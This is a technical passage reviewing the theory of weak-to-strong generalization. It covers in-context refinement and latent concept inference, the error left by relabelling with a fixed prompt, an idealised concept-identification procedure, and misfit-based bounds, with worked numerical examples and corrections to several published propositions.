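The exact rate is also unreliable when the noise is very low. As σ² shrinks, the printed rate for a biased teacher grows without limit, which can't be right. On the question (1, 0.6), the weak model's answer matches the wrong concept exactly, so with almost no noise this one example is overwhelming evidence for the wrong concept. A short prompt will sometimes contain mostly such questions, however small the noise is. The error still shrinks exponentially as the number of examples grows, but the questions limit the rate.

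### When the examples favour another concept

Now suppose the weak model is at (0.3, 0.6), so it follows the wanted rule faintly and the unwanted rule more strongly. Its squared distance is 0.85 from the right concept and 0.25 from the wrong one, so the average change in log-odds is (0.25 − 0.85)/1.5 = −0.4 per example. The table gives the weight on the wrong concept at the average log-odds, starting from a prior of (0.7, 0.3).

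| Examples in the prompt | Weak model at (0.6, 0) | Weak model at (0.3, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.00014 | 0.96 |
| 20 | below 0.0000001 | 0.999 |

After ten examples in the right-hand column, the new answers have an error of about 1.84. The weak model's error is 0.85, and the strong model's initial error was 0.18. Direct training on the weak labels could not have raised the error above 0.85, because the student stays between the two models. Refinement does worse because the strong model picks the wrong concept and applies it accurately.

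A trainer might not notice if the model has settled on the wrong concept, because its new answers still become more consistent with each other as the number of examples grows, which looks like success. Without correct labels, the trainer can't tell from this consistency which concept the model is using.

The theorem's assumptions exclude this case by requiring the weak model to be at right angles to every unwanted concept, which is stricter than necessary. When the concepts are orthonormal, the log-odds rise on average whenever βʷ · β₁ is greater than βʷ · β₂, so a weak model at (0.5, 0.3) would also work. The weak model only has to resemble the wanted concept more than any other concept the strong model has. This is harder than it sounds, because a large language model presumably has a great many concepts, including possible rivals such as the pirate who is careless with facts.

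### The same condition for text

Language models produce words rather than numbers, and the delimiters between examples, such as line breaks, may affect what they infer. Somerstep and colleagues therefore extend the theory to the hidden Markov version of a concept. There, the weak model has the right probabilities for moving between states but the wrong ones for the words each state produces. In the pirate example, it moves through an answer as a pirate would but picks some wrong words.

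The result uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(A ‖ B), which measures how easily samples from A can be told apart from samples from B. It is the average, over samples from A, of the log of A's probability divided by B's, and it is zero if the two distributions are the same. Write Pₖ for the strong model's text under concept k and P'ₖ for the weak model's. Theorem B.4 states that the strong model's most probable answer converges to the right one, as the number of examples grows, if for every other concept k

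KL(P'ₖ* ‖ P'ₖ) > KL(P'ₖ* ‖ Pₖ*) + ε_delim

The left side is the separability of the concepts, or how different the weak model's text would be if it followed k instead of k*. The divergence on the right measures the weakness of the examples, or how far the weak model's text is from what the strong model would write under the same concept. A poor teacher can therefore convey a distinctive concept, such as a pirate persona, but a subtle one needs a better teacher. A careful style of mathematical reasoning is probably one of the subtler concepts.

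The last term, ε_delim, is the cost of the delimiters. Xie and colleagues, whose proof this extends, define it as

ε_delim = 2(log c₂ − log c₁) + log c₄ − log c₃

Here c₂ is an upper limit on the probability that a wrong concept moves to a delimiter, and c₁ is a lower limit on the same probability for the right concept. The other two constants are the lower and upper limits on the probability that a text begins with a delimiter. If c₂ is twice c₁, the first part alone is about 1.4 per example. A concept in which line breaks are common, such as verse, could therefore become more probable merely because the prompt contains many line breaks.

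The comparison on the left side has a gap, because it sets the weak model against itself. Suppose that the weak model's clumsy pirate writes exactly as the strong model would write as a drunken sailor. The strong model will then infer the drunken sailor, even if the weak model's own drunken sailor sounds quite different. To rule this out, the theorem also assumes that the strong model's version of any other concept k fits the weak labels no better, on average, than the weak model's version of k does. In this case the strong model's drunken sailor fits them perfectly, so the assumption fails. (The printed assumption has a logarithm on only one side, but the proof needs it on both.)

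Without that assumption, and leaving aside the delimiter terms, KL(P'ₖ* ‖ Pₖ) must exceed KL(P'ₖ* ‖ Pₖ*), so that the weak text is closer to the strong model's version of the right concept than to its version of any other. The linear example meets this condition. For the weak model at (0.6, 0), the two divergences are 0.91 and 0.11, and their difference is the gain of 0.8 per example.

Two reassuring results from Xie and colleagues don't carry over so easily to weak examples. In their setting, longer examples help because they contain more evidence about the concept, while the delimiter term stays the same. But a weak model makes mistakes throughout its answers, so longer answers increase the weakness term as well as the separability. Xie and colleagues also prove that the error stays small when the model can't distinguish two concepts, because such concepts produce similar text. With a weak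 teacher, the condition for distinguishing two concepts can fail even when they are very different, because the teacher's text is so poor. The strong model may then settle on a concept that leads to quite different answers.

### When more examples lead to copying

So far each concept has been a single fixed rule, which means the strong model can choose between rules but can't adjust them. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (Lin and Lee, 2024) lets each concept be a cluster of similar rules around a centre. The examples then change the weights on the clusters, as before, but they also move the centre of each cluster towards whatever rule fits the examples best, which is the weak model's rule when the examples are flawed.

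In the two-concept example, suppose the coefficients in each cluster have a standard deviation of 0.05. The centre of the right cluster starts at 1 in the first coordinate, and the weak model is at 0.6. The centre moves only to about 0.99 after ten examples, but it reaches 0.90 after 100 and 0.69 after 1,000. By then the strong model can express the weak model's mistake, so it no longer filters that mistake out and is close to copying the weak model.

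Lin and Lee prove an upper bound on the error with the same shape. When the clusters are narrow enough, one part of the bound shrinks exponentially with the number of examples, while another grows with the square of that number until it reaches the level of the weak labels' systematic error. They found the same pattern in GPT-4 when they gave it examples of a deliberately altered form of addition. Measured against ordinary addition, its error rate fell from 75% with no examples to 34% with two, then rose to 85% with sixteen.

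Their analysis covers linear rules and assumes that the labels in the prompt have no random noise, so it doesn't give a safe number of examples for a language model. It does suggest that a trainer shouldn't simply fill the prompt with weak labels. Somerstep and colleagues' prompts of two to five examples give the model few weak labels to copy, but also less evidence about the concept.

### Naming the concept first

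In an appendix, Somerstep and colleagues describe a variant called infer-and-respond, which removes the weak labels from the prompt before the strong model answers. The trainer divides the labelled data into batches and asks the strong model to summarise the common style of each batch in one sentence. The trainer then gives the model this sentence and a question in a new prompt, and asks for an answer in that style.

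They illustrate it with a task in which the strong model must learn to explain science through analogies. Llama-2-7B's answer to a question about the principle of least action in physics compares the principle to a river flowing down a mountain but explains little of the principle itself. From weak labels like this, the strong model infers a style that is "friendly and engaging" and uses relatable examples and metaphors. Its own answer compares the principle to finding the quickest way across a crowded city, then explains that physicists consider all the possible paths of an object and calculate the action for each.

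This variant was introduced to transfer style more strongly, and the mixture picture suggests why it might, though no theorem covers it. Naming the concept in a sentence replaces a weighted mixture of concepts with a single concept, so no weight is left on the model's usual persona. The weak labels are no longer in the prompt, so the strong model can't copy their mistakes, and a person can check the sentence that names the concept. But a wrong summary affects every answer in its batch. The trainer also helps the model by telling it to look for a style or an explanation technique, since the weak labels alone wouldn't specify what sort of concept matters.

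### Correcting one answer at a time

Sometimes the trainer doesn't want the strong model to infer a concept from the weak labels. Somerstep and colleagues give the example of teaching a model to write more often about women in male-dominated professions. Their weak labels are biographies of real women with deliberate factual errors. One describes the astronomer Vera Rubin as a French botanist with a Nobel Prize in Literature. When they asked the strong model to infer the values behind these labels, it picked up harmful values because the errors misrepresented the women's achievements.

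Their alternative, ask-to-improve, shows the strong model one question with its weak answer and asks for a better answer. The trainer then fine-tunes the model on the improved answers. The procedure never asks for a concept, but the 2025 paper by Somerstep and colleagues still analyses it as concept inference from a single label. The weight on a wrong concept k is at most about

p(k | x) · exp( −a · Δₖ²(x) )

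where a is a constant and Δₖ(x) is the gap between the weak model's average answer and the answer that the strong model would expect from a weak model following concept k. If this gap is large for every wrong concept, the improved answer will almost always keep the right one. The method fails if the gap is large for the right concept too, because the weak model's mistakes have made its answer unrecognisable.

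If there is only one label and it is misleading, no other examples can outweigh it. In the two-concept example, a single average label reduces the weight on the wrong concept from 0.3 to only 0.16, and a label for the question (1, 0.6) increases that weight.

The formula also assumes that the weak answer affects the new one only through the choice of concept, but a model may simply repeat a false statement it reads about the question it is answering. One corrupted biography described the aerospace engineer Judith Love Cohen as a marine biologist who had helped save the crew of a fictional ship, the Arctic Explorer 13. The strong model corrected her profession but kept the story about the ship. This is less likely with in-context refinement, because the strong model sees weak answers only to other questions.

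## Theory: the error that relabelling leaves, and how it could be removed

The guarantee for refinement covers a trainer who wants a single concept and can keep adding examples to the prompt. Somerstep and colleagues (2025) allow a wider range of targets and fix the prompt's length. Refinement then leaves an error that doesn't shrink, no matter how many questions the strong model relabels. The paper also describes a procedure that would, in theory, remove this error, so it comes from how refinement uses the weak labels and not from the labels themselves.

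### Four variables

The wider model has four variables: the question X, the concept K, the strong model's answer Y and the weak model's answer Y'. Somerstep and colleagues connect them in a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the one directly influences the other. Arrows run from the question to the concept, and from both the question and the concept to each of the answers. No arrow joins the two answers, so once the question and the concept are fixed, the answers are independent of each other:

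p(y, y' | x, k) = p(y | x, k) · p(y' | x, k)

The missing arrow represents the assumption that a weak label can affect the strong model's answer only by changing which concept the strong model infers. Real models can break this assumption, as the strong model did when it kept the false story about the Arctic Explorer 13.

| Part of the process | Source, P | Target, Q |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | The trainer's questions | The same |
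| Concept weights for a question | The strong model's usual mixture | The mixture the trainer wants |
| Strong answers under a given concept | The strong model's own | The same |
| Weak labels under a given concept | What the strong model expects a weak label to look like | What the weak model actually writes |

The last row is new. The strong model may treat a weak label as likely to contain mistakes, but we can't expect it to predict exactly which mistakes this weak model makes. Its estimate of how well a label fits each concept is therefore wrong.

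The target can now be a mixture. A maritime museum, for example, might want a chatbot that usually answers as a pirate but sometimes in an ordinary voice, depending on the question. The weight on concept k for question x is

πₖ · gₖ(x) / Σⱼ πⱼ · gⱼ(x)

where πₖ is the concept's overall weight and gₖ(x) measures how typical the question is of that concept. Only the overall weights differ between source and target, which limits what the trainer can ask for. Suppose the odds of a pirate answer are 1 to 10 for questions about ships and 1 to 1,000 for questions about first aid. Alignment can multiply both odds by 100, to 10 to 1 and 1 to 10. It can't make the pirate common in first-aid answers and rare in answers about ships.

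### A stricter standard

Somerstep and colleagues require that the trainer's estimate converge to the target as the numbers of strong answers and weak labels grow, and that neither kind of data alone be enough to reach it.

Convergence is a much higher standard than outperforming the weak model or the original strong model. A method that doesn't meet it can still be the best one available.

The other requirement concerns the problem rather than the method. It excludes a weak model whose mistakes are only noise, because training on the weak labels alone could then reach the target. It also excludes a strong model that already has the right concept weights. Training on weak labels alone therefore fails by assumption, and the remaining question is whether adding the strong model's own answers can make it succeed.

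In general it can't. As in the linear case, a flexible enough student with unlimited data ends up at a weighted average of the weak model, with weight γ, and the strong model's starting point, with weight 1 − γ. Its squared error has the same three terms as before. The published Proposition 3.1 uses 1 − γ instead of (1 − γ)² in the strong model's term and omits the factor of two from the last term, so the bound as printed can be false.

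In the two-concept example, let the target be the mixture (0.8, 0.2), and let the strong model start at (0.5, 0.5). The weak model again gives answers that are 40% too small, so it is at (0.48, 0.12). Halfway between the two models, the student's error is 0.108, which is below the printed lower bound of 0.135. The correct formula still supports the paper's conclusion, because the error is above zero for every γ, and even the best blend has an error of about 0.099.

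### Where the refined labels go wrong

As described earlier, the new answers mix the strong model's own answers under each concept k, with weights q̂(k | x). Let v stand for the weak labels that the strong model reads before it answers question x. Averaging its weight on concept k over the labels it might read gives

q̂(k | x) = ∫ p(k | x, v) · q(v | x) dv

The weak labels in turn depend on the concept k' that the weak model was following:

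q(v | x) = Σₖ' q(k' | x) · q(v | x, k')

Putting the second line into the first gives

q̂(k | x) = Σₖ' C(k | k') · q(k' | x)

with C(k | k') = ∫ p(k | x, v) · q(v | x, k') dv

Each entry C(k | k') of the confusion matrix is the average weight that the strong model puts on concept k when the weak labels follow k'. By Proposition 3.2 of the 2025 paper, the new answers have the right content under each concept, but the concepts appear in the wrong proportions because the target's weights have been multiplied by the confusion matrix.

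Some numbers of this reference's own, not the paper's, make the effect visible. Let the target weights be (0.8, 0.2), and suppose the strong model puts 90% of its weight on the right concept whichever concept the weak labels follow. The refined weights are then

0.9 · 0.8 + 0.1 · 0.2 = 0.74 for the first concept

0.1 · 0.8 + 0.9 · 0.2 = 0.26 for the second

Increasing the number of relabelled questions from a thousand to a million turns the trainer's rough estimate of (0.74, 0.26) into a very precise one, but it doesn't change the value being estimated.

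Imperfect recognition, such as the 10% of misplaced weight here, doesn't have to change the proportions. If a model starts from the correct weights, judges the evidence correctly and updates by Bayes' rule, its final weights will on average equal its starting weights. A strong model that began at (0.8, 0.2) and knew exactly how the weak model writes would still misread individual labels, but its mistakes in the two directions would balance, leaving the refined weights at (0.8, 0.2).

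The error therefore comes from wrong starting weights and wrong expectations about the weak labels. If the strong model began at (0.5, 0.5), the starting weights alone would give the numbers above. Refinement moves one weight from 0.5 towards 0.8 but covers only four-fifths of the distance. The effect of wrong expectations is harder to predict, and they can push the weights in any direction.

Both methods are inconsistent, but the refined model's error is much smaller. In the linear version, its weights of (0.74, 0.26) are at a squared distance of 0.0072 from the target, compared with 0.099 for the best blend of the strong and weak models. For the museum's chatbot, the refined model would use the ordinary voice in 26% of its answers instead of the 20% the museum wanted, and every answer would still have the strong model's factual accuracy.

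### Why this doesn't contradict the earlier theorem

The error of refinement goes to zero in the earlier theorem but not in the 2025 paper. Both results can be true because a different quantity grows in each.

In the 2024 theorem of Somerstep and colleagues, the target is a single concept and the number of examples in the prompt grows without limit. The strong model then becomes certain of the concept, so the confusion matrix no longer does harm. The 2025 paper fixes the number of examples and increases only the number of questions. With a single target concept and 90% recognition, the refined weights would stay at (0.9, 0.1). The weight on a wrong concept reaches exactly zero only if that concept could never have produced the examples, which is rarely true of ordinary text.

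The fixed prompt is the more realistic case for a trainer. Prompts have a maximum length, and Lin and Lee's results suggest that the strong model starts to copy the weak model's mistakes when the prompt contains too many of them.

A mixed target raises a further problem, which longer prompts can make worse. The derivation assumes that all the weak labels in v come from the same concept k'. This is exact when the strong model corrects one label at a time. But the same paper also describes the examples in a prompt as independent draws from the weak model, so if the target is (0.8, 0.2), roughly one example in five will follow the second concept.

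A strong model that assumes one concept per prompt will look for the concept that best explains the whole set. In the two-concept example, with the same noise as before, each label from the first concept adds 0.8 to the log-odds on average and each label from the second subtracts 0.8. The average gain is

0.8 · 0.8 − 0.2 · 0.8 = 0.48 per example

As the prompt grows, the refined weights therefore approach (1, 0), where the squared distance from the target is 0.08, about eleven times the error at (0.74, 0.26). Longer prompts would help only if each prompt contained examples of a single concept and 80% of the prompts used the first concept. The trainer can't arrange this directly because the concepts are unobserved.

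### Undoing the confusion

If the trainer knew the confusion matrix, they could compute the true weights from the refined ones. In the example, refinement turns a true weight w on the first concept into 0.1 + 0.8w, so a refined weight of 0.74 comes from a true weight of 0.8.

Statisticians use this calculation to correct for label shift. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) consider medical diagnosis when the proportion of patients with a disease changes but its symptoms do not. They prove that the new proportion can be recovered even from a biased and inaccurate classifier if its confusion matrix is invertible, meaning that different true proportions always lead to different predicted ones. A classifier that is right half the time on each of two diseases fails this condition, because its predicted proportions are (0.5, 0.5)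 whatever the true ones are. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) shows that methods based on a confusion matrix can determine the proportions if and only if the matrix is invertible. *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies* (2022) applies the same inversion to groups that are not directly observed, which is closer to the problem here.

Even so, the correction doesn't carry over easily to weak labels. A hospital can measure its classifier's mistakes on past patients with known diagnoses, and these measurements remain valid because each disease still causes the same symptoms. But the trainer has no weak labels whose concepts are known. Measurements on the source would also be unreliable, because the weak labels under each concept may differ between source and target.

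By the average-belief argument, repeating the refinement should also reduce the error, though Somerstep and colleagues don't consider this remedy. After one round of fine-tuning, the student starts from weights of (0.74, 0.26) instead of (0.5, 0.5). These are less wrong, so relabelling the questions again, with the original weak labels as context, should bring the student closer to the correct weights. Suppose each weak label provides a single yes-or-no clue about the concept, just strong enough for 90% recognition in the first round. The weight on the first concept is then 0.74 after one round, 0.785 after two and 0.796 after three, approaching 0.8.

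This is the expectation–maximisation algorithm, a standard way to estimate the proportions of a mixture. It removes only the error caused by the starting weights. If the strong model also has wrong expectations about the weak labels, the repeated rounds will generally converge to the wrong proportions. The argument also assumes that fine-tuning changes only the strong model's concept weights, which is a strong assumption for a real model.

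### Identifying the concepts first

The 2025 paper's own solution is to take both sets of data apart before combining them. Somerstep and colleagues call the procedure latent concept identification. It has four steps:

1. Fit a mixture to the strong model's answers. This gives the strong model's version of each concept.
2. Fit a mixture to the weak labels. This gives the weak model's version of each concept and the proportions in which the target uses them.
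3. Match each of the weak model's concepts to the most similar one on the source side.
4. Build the final model from the strong model's version of each concept and the target's proportions.

Both fits use maximum likelihood, which means choosing the rules and proportions that make the observed answers most probable.

In the two-concept example, fitting the strong model's answers gives the rules (1, 0) and (0, 1), each with weight 0.5. Fitting the weak labels gives the rules (0.6, 0), with weight 0.8, and (0, 0.6), with weight 0.2. The rule (0.6, 0) has a squared distance of 0.16 from (1, 0) and 1.36 from (0, 1), so it is matched to (1, 0). Likewise, (0, 0.6) is matched to (0, 1). The final model assigns weight 0.8 to (1, 0) and 0.2 to (0, 1), which is exactly the target.

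The answers that are 40% too small affect only the matching, because the trainer discards the weak model's versions of the rules once the matching is done. Weak-label training keeps those versions, while refinement discards them but gets the proportions wrong.

The published version matches the weak model's rules to the rules that the strong model expects weak labels to follow. A trainer could estimate these expected rules from answers the weak model gave before it was trained on the wanted behaviour, since it probably makes similar mistakes before and after. If those answers aren't available, the trainer can match the weak model's rules directly to the strong model's own rules, as in the example.

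### When the data reveal the concepts

The procedure works only if each mixture is identifiable, meaning that only one set of rules and proportions (ignoring the order of the concepts) produces its distribution of answers.

Suppose a model has a formal persona, a casual persona and a third that picks one of the two styles at random for each answer. A trainer who sees half formal and half casual answers can't tell whether they come from the third persona or from an equal mixture of the other two. Proposition 4.2 of the 2025 paper excludes such cases by requiring the concepts' answer distributions to be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, even with negative weights. The functions gₖ must also be linearly independent. For linear rules, it is enough that the coefficient vectors are linearly independent, as orthonormal vectors always are.

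Text is harder because the states that produce the words are hidden too. In the hidden Markov version, a concept is a table of probabilities for moving between states. Somerstep and colleagues prove identifiability for this version by borrowing an assumption from topic modelling, that every state has an anchor word which only that state can produce. In the earlier biography example, "Einstein" might be an anchor word for the state that produces names.

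Anchor words reveal the sequence of hidden states behind a text. The proof then uses a loop of states that is more probable under one concept than under another. Suppose that going from name to nationality and back has a probability of 0.5 under one concept and 0.4 under the other. A text that goes round the loop once is only weak evidence for the first concept, because the ratio of the probabilities is 1.25, but after 20 rounds the ratio is about 87. The result therefore requires arbitrarily long texts.

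Somerstep and colleagues call the anchor-word assumption fairly strong. Many words can have more than one role in a sentence ("Polish" can be a nationality or a language), and it isn't clear what the hidden states of a real language model would be. The linear result is therefore better supported than the one for text.

### Matching the concepts

Identifying the two mixtures separately isn't enough, because a fitted mixture doesn't come with names for its parts. The procedure needs to know which of the weak model's concepts corresponds to which of the strong model's. Assumption 4.5 requires that, for some numbers c and Δ above zero,

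- the weak model's version of each concept is within a squared distance c of the version that the strong model expects
- it is further than c + Δ from the expected version of every other concept

In the example, c could be 0.2 and Δ could be 1. The weak model at (0.3, 0.6), with which refinement went wrong earlier, fails the condition, and the procedure would also match it to the wrong concept. Identification removes the error that a fixed prompt leaves, but it can't correct a weak model that resembles the wrong concept more than the right one.

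The proof of the matching step adds squared distances as though they were ordinary distances, which is not valid in general. So when there is little data, the gap Δ has to be larger than the paper states. With a fixed gap and enough data, the matching still succeeds.

A trainer can't verify the matching condition from the data they have. Weak labels that follow (0.3, 0.6) could come from a very poor demonstration of the first concept or a better demonstration of the second, and both the labels and the strong model's answers would be the same in either case. Li and Cai's impossibility result, in which a trainer without correct labels can't tell two situations apart, rests on the same kind of ambiguity. The identification procedure avoids this ambiguity by assuming that the weak model's version of a concept is always the nearest match. That assumption seems safe enough for a pirate persona,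 but it is less safe when the alternatives are similar, such as honest answers and answers that merely sound honest to the weak model.

### How much data it would take

The convergence result depends on how precisely maximum likelihood can estimate the parts of a mixture. Suppose that, with n data points, the squared error of each estimated part is at most (log n / n)^α with high probability. Somerstep and colleagues prove that the final model's error, measured as an unsquared distance, then shrinks as n^(−α/2), ignoring logarithms, where n is now the size of the smaller data set.

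For linear rules, they take α = 1/4 from earlier work on mixtures, which gives a final rate of n^(−1/8). That rate appears too pessimistic. *Convergence Rates for Gaussian Mixtures of Experts* (Ho, Yang and Jordan, 2019) bounds the distance itself, not its square, by (log n / n)^(1/4). Squaring this bound gives α = 1/2, so the final rate should be n^(−1/4).

| α | Rate of the final error | Data needed to halve the error | Data needed to cut it to a tenth |
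|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | n^(−1/2) | 4 times as much | 100 times as much |
| 1/2 | n^(−1/4) | 16 times as much | 10,000 times as much |
| 1/4 | n^(−1/8) | 256 times as much | 100 million times as much |

Even the corrected rate, about n^(−1/4) for n data points, is slow. It applies when the trainer fits more concepts than the data contain. A trainer would probably do this with a language model to be safe, because nobody can count the model's concepts. Two fitted concepts can then approximate the same real concept, each a small distance δ to either side of it. The effects of these two deviations on the answers largely cancel, leaving a difference of order δ². With n data points, the trainer can detect differences of about n^(−1/2), and so can estimate δ only to within about n^(−1/4). Ho and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this rate in general.

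The n^(−1/4) rate applies to linear rules without a constant term, like those in the main theory. If each rule can also have its own constant term, that term can trade off against the noise variance, and Ho and colleagues show that some parts of the mixture then become much harder to estimate.

The procedure takes the detailed rules from the strong model, which the trainer can query as often as their budget allows. It needs the weak labels only for the proportions and enough detail to do the matching. In Ho and colleagues' setting, the error in the estimated proportions shrinks at about n^(−1/2), faster than the error in the estimated rules. The number of weak labels may therefore matter less than the general bound suggests, although the 2025 paper doesn't prove a separate rate for them.

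A faster rate is also possible if the trainer only wants the average answer. *On Least Square Estimation in Softmax Gating Mixture of Experts* (2024) proves that least squares can learn the overall function of a mixture at a rate of about n^(−1/2), even when the concept weights depend on the question. But applied to weak labels, this would give a precise estimate of the weak model's average answer, including its mistakes. The identification procedure must still separate the concepts, which is the slow part.

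### Why the procedure is idealised

Somerstep and colleagues developed their procedure to show that better methods could exist. They call it idealised and impractical to implement, and their abstract describes oracle methods of this kind as computationally intractable. They also warn that the procedure may not suit real tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

The theory assumes that the trainer knows the mathematical form of each concept's answers and only needs to estimate its parameters. For a linear rule with normal noise, the parameters are a short list of numbers. But for a language model, each concept is a probability distribution over whole texts, and nobody has a formula for it. Even with a formula, the maximum-likelihood fit of a mixture can be difficult to find, because an algorithm may stop at a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall.

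A cruder alternative to these fits is to sort the strong model's answers into clusters and fine-tune on the cluster closest to the weak labels. Somerstep and colleagues test this on a persona task, where it requires only that answers in the two personas look different enough to separate. The infer-and-respond variant of refinement also makes the concept explicit, by having the strong model describe it in a sentence.

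Both substitutes need a concept that a clustering algorithm or a short description can pick out. A pirate's voice, which appears in almost every sentence, is easier to pick out than a sound method of solving equations, which may differ from an unsound one in a single step. It also isn't obvious what the separate concepts in mathematics would be, so a trainer wouldn't know what to cluster or match.

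## Theory: how misfit, projection and feature-learning analyses reach other verdicts

Somerstep and colleagues' case against training on weak labels depends on the student being able to copy every mistake its teacher makes. Other theorists have studied students that can't copy them all, and several have proved that plain weak-label training produces a student better than its teacher. These theorems are compatible with the latent-concept theorems because the two groups restrict different things and compare the student with different models.

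### Misfit as a measure of gain

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, attribute the difference between a weak and a strong model to their representations, the features each computes from an input. A model with good features only has to learn a simple function of them during fine-tuning. They compare this to learning Italian, which is easier for someone who knows Spanish and French than for someone who speaks only English.

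In their model, the strong model's features stay fixed and the trainer picks a function of those features from some class. The student is the function in the class that comes closest to the weak model's answers, measured by average squared difference. The theorem needs the class to be convex, meaning that a weighted average of any two functions in the class is also in the class. The class must also contain the target. The linear functions of the features form a convex class, and this is the class a trainer uses when they fine-tune only the last layer of a network. There is no restriction on the weak model's mistakes. The result is

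student's error ≤ weak model's error − misfit

where the misfit is the average squared disagreement between the trained student and the weak labels. If the student still disagrees with its teacher after fitting the weak labels as closely as it can, it is better than the teacher by at least the size of the disagreement.

The proof is geometric. Treat each function as a point, and let the squared distance between two points be the average squared difference between their answers. Write w for the weak model, t for the target and s for the student, which is the point of the class closest to w. Since the class is convex and contains t, a small step from s straight towards t stays inside the class. That step can't lead closer to w, because s is already the closest point. The angle at s between the directions to w and t is therefore at least 90 degrees, which gives

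‖w − t‖² ≥ ‖w − s‖² + ‖s − t‖²

The left side is the weak model's error, and the right side is the misfit plus the student's error. If the class contains all linear functions of the features, a step directly away from t also stays in the class, so the angle is exactly 90 degrees and the gain equals the misfit.

The earlier example with a third coordinate is a case of this. The weak model was at (0.6, 0, 0.5) and the student ended up at (0.6, 0, 0). The misfit between them, measured like the error as a squared distance between coefficients, is 0.5² = 0.25. Adding the student's error of 0.16 gives the weak model's error of 0.41.

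A second theorem relaxes the assumptions. If the best function in the class has error ε and the trainer has n weak labels, the inequality holds up to extra terms of order √ε and n^(−1/4). Halving the second term takes 16 times as many labels, so a small misfit guarantees little unless there is a lot of data.

Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the inequality to a broad family of losses that includes cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. However, the student has to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence with its own output as the first argument, which reverses the order used in standard training.

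### When disagreement is not improvement

In simulations, Charikar and colleagues used a two-layer network as the weak model and an eight-layer network as the strong one. Both learned their features from the same ten artificial tasks. On 100 new tasks, the strong model's gain over the weak model almost exactly equaled the misfit.

They then swapped the two networks, and the misfit now matched the accuracy the student lost relative to its teacher. The same reversal occurred without a swap when they cut the pre-training data from ten tasks with 2,000 examples each to five tasks with 250 each. With so little data, the smaller network learned better features, so the "strong" student was really the weaker model.

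Li and Cai have an exact formula that accounts for both results. For a student that learns by projection onto a linear class,

gain = filtered error − A

The filtered error is the part of the weak model's error that the student can't represent, and A is the error the student would have even with correct labels. Charikar and colleagues' first theorem covers the case where A is zero. If the teacher is nearly perfect, there is almost no error to filter, so the gain is about −A. All of the disagreement then comes from A.

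A large misfit between student and teacher can mean either that the student has rejected the teacher's mistakes or that it can't represent the right answer. The trainer can take it as a good sign only if they already have reason to believe that the student can represent the right answer. For a language model, this means assuming that the strong model's features are good enough for the task.

Charikar and colleagues also tested their theory on real data by predicting molecular properties such as solubility. The strong model was a 12-layer network with long pre-training, and the weak models were two-layer networks of various widths. To choose among students trained by different weak models, they suggest taking the one with the smallest difference between its teacher's error and its misfit. On one data set, this rule picked the best of eight students, which had a difference of 0.90 and a true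 error of 1.07.

The true error should have been at most 0.90 under the first theorem. All eight students in that test had errors 0.04 to 0.17 above the corresponding limit, so the extra terms of the second theorem were not negligible. The rule also requires correct labels, because the trainer must measure each weak model's error.

A teacher that produces a large gain can still leave its student with a large error. This matters for the question, raised by Charikar and colleagues, of how to obtain weak models with a large misfit, meaning teachers that their students disagree with strongly. The misfit measures the teacher's errors that the student avoids, but the student's final error depends on the ones it copies. The teacher at (0.6, 0, 0.5) produces a gain of 0.25 and leaves the student with an error of 0.16, while a teacher at (0.9, 0, 0) produces no gain and leaves an error of 0.01. Li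 and Cai prove that choosing teachers by their gain can be arbitrarily worse than choosing by the student's final error. They also show that a trainer who knows the target is in the class can work out every gain without correct labels but may still not know which combination of teachers is best.

### Why this does not contradict the latent-concept result

In the linear mixture model, the student can represent any linear rule. This class of rules is convex and contains the target, so Charikar and colleagues' theorem applies when there is no penalty. But the class also contains the weak model, which fits its own labels exactly, so the student copies it. The misfit is then zero, and the inequality guarantees only that the student is no worse than its teacher.

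Penalising the student's distance from the strong model's starting point has the same effect as limiting it, so the student is effectively the closest point to the weak model within a ball around that starting point. A ball is convex, so the misfit inequality holds whenever the ball contains the target.

In the two-concept example with a prior of (0.7, 0.3), the target is 0.42 from the starting point and the weak model is only 0.32 from it. Any ball around that point large enough to contain the target also contains the weak model, so the student copies the weak model. In a smaller ball, the theorem no longer applies and its conclusion can be false. At γ = 0.2, for instance, the student's misfit is 0.064, but its error is 0.160, the same as the weak model's.

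With a prior of (0.9, 0.1), the strong model starts closer to the target, at a distance of 0.14. At γ = 0.6 the ball has a radius of 0.19, so the theorem applies. The misfit is 0.016, which guarantees an error of at most 0.144, and the student's actual error is 0.080. The misfit theorem is correct here, but it doesn't account for the fact that the untouched strong model was better than the student.

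### Projecting onto the strong model's concepts

Somerstep and colleagues also use the same geometry, on a smaller set. Before they introduce refinement, they imagine a trainer who can see the strong model's answers under each concept separately. The trainer replaces the weak labels with the closest point in the convex hull of those answers. In the two-concept example, the hull is the segment between the two concepts, and the labels move from (0.6, 0) to (0.8, 0.2).

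The new labels have an error of 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. Their misfit, the squared distance from the weak model, is also 0.08, and together they equal the weak model's error of 0.16. Projection onto the set of all linear rules would leave the weak labels unchanged. Projection onto the segment removes half of the error because the weak model isn't on the segment, but the other half remains no matter how many weak labels there are.

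Proposition 3.4 gives a general bound. Let μ be the list of correct average answers to n questions, ŷ the projected labels and ε' the errors in the weak labels. If μ is in the hull, then

(1/n) · E‖ŷ − μ‖² ≤ (1/n) · E[ max (ε' · θ)² ]

where the maximum is over the unit vectors θ that point from the target into the hull. Only errors in these directions survive. In the example, the only such direction is from (1, 0) towards (0, 1). The weak model's error, (−0.4, 0), has a component of 0.28 in that direction, whose square is 0.08, so here the bound is exact.

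Somerstep and colleagues describe the right side as much smaller than the original error, (1/n)‖ε'‖². This is true for random noise, because the hull of K concepts has at most K − 1 dimensions, so at most a fraction (K − 1)/n of the noise variance remains after projection. With two concepts and 100 weak labels, projection removes at least 99% of the variance on average.

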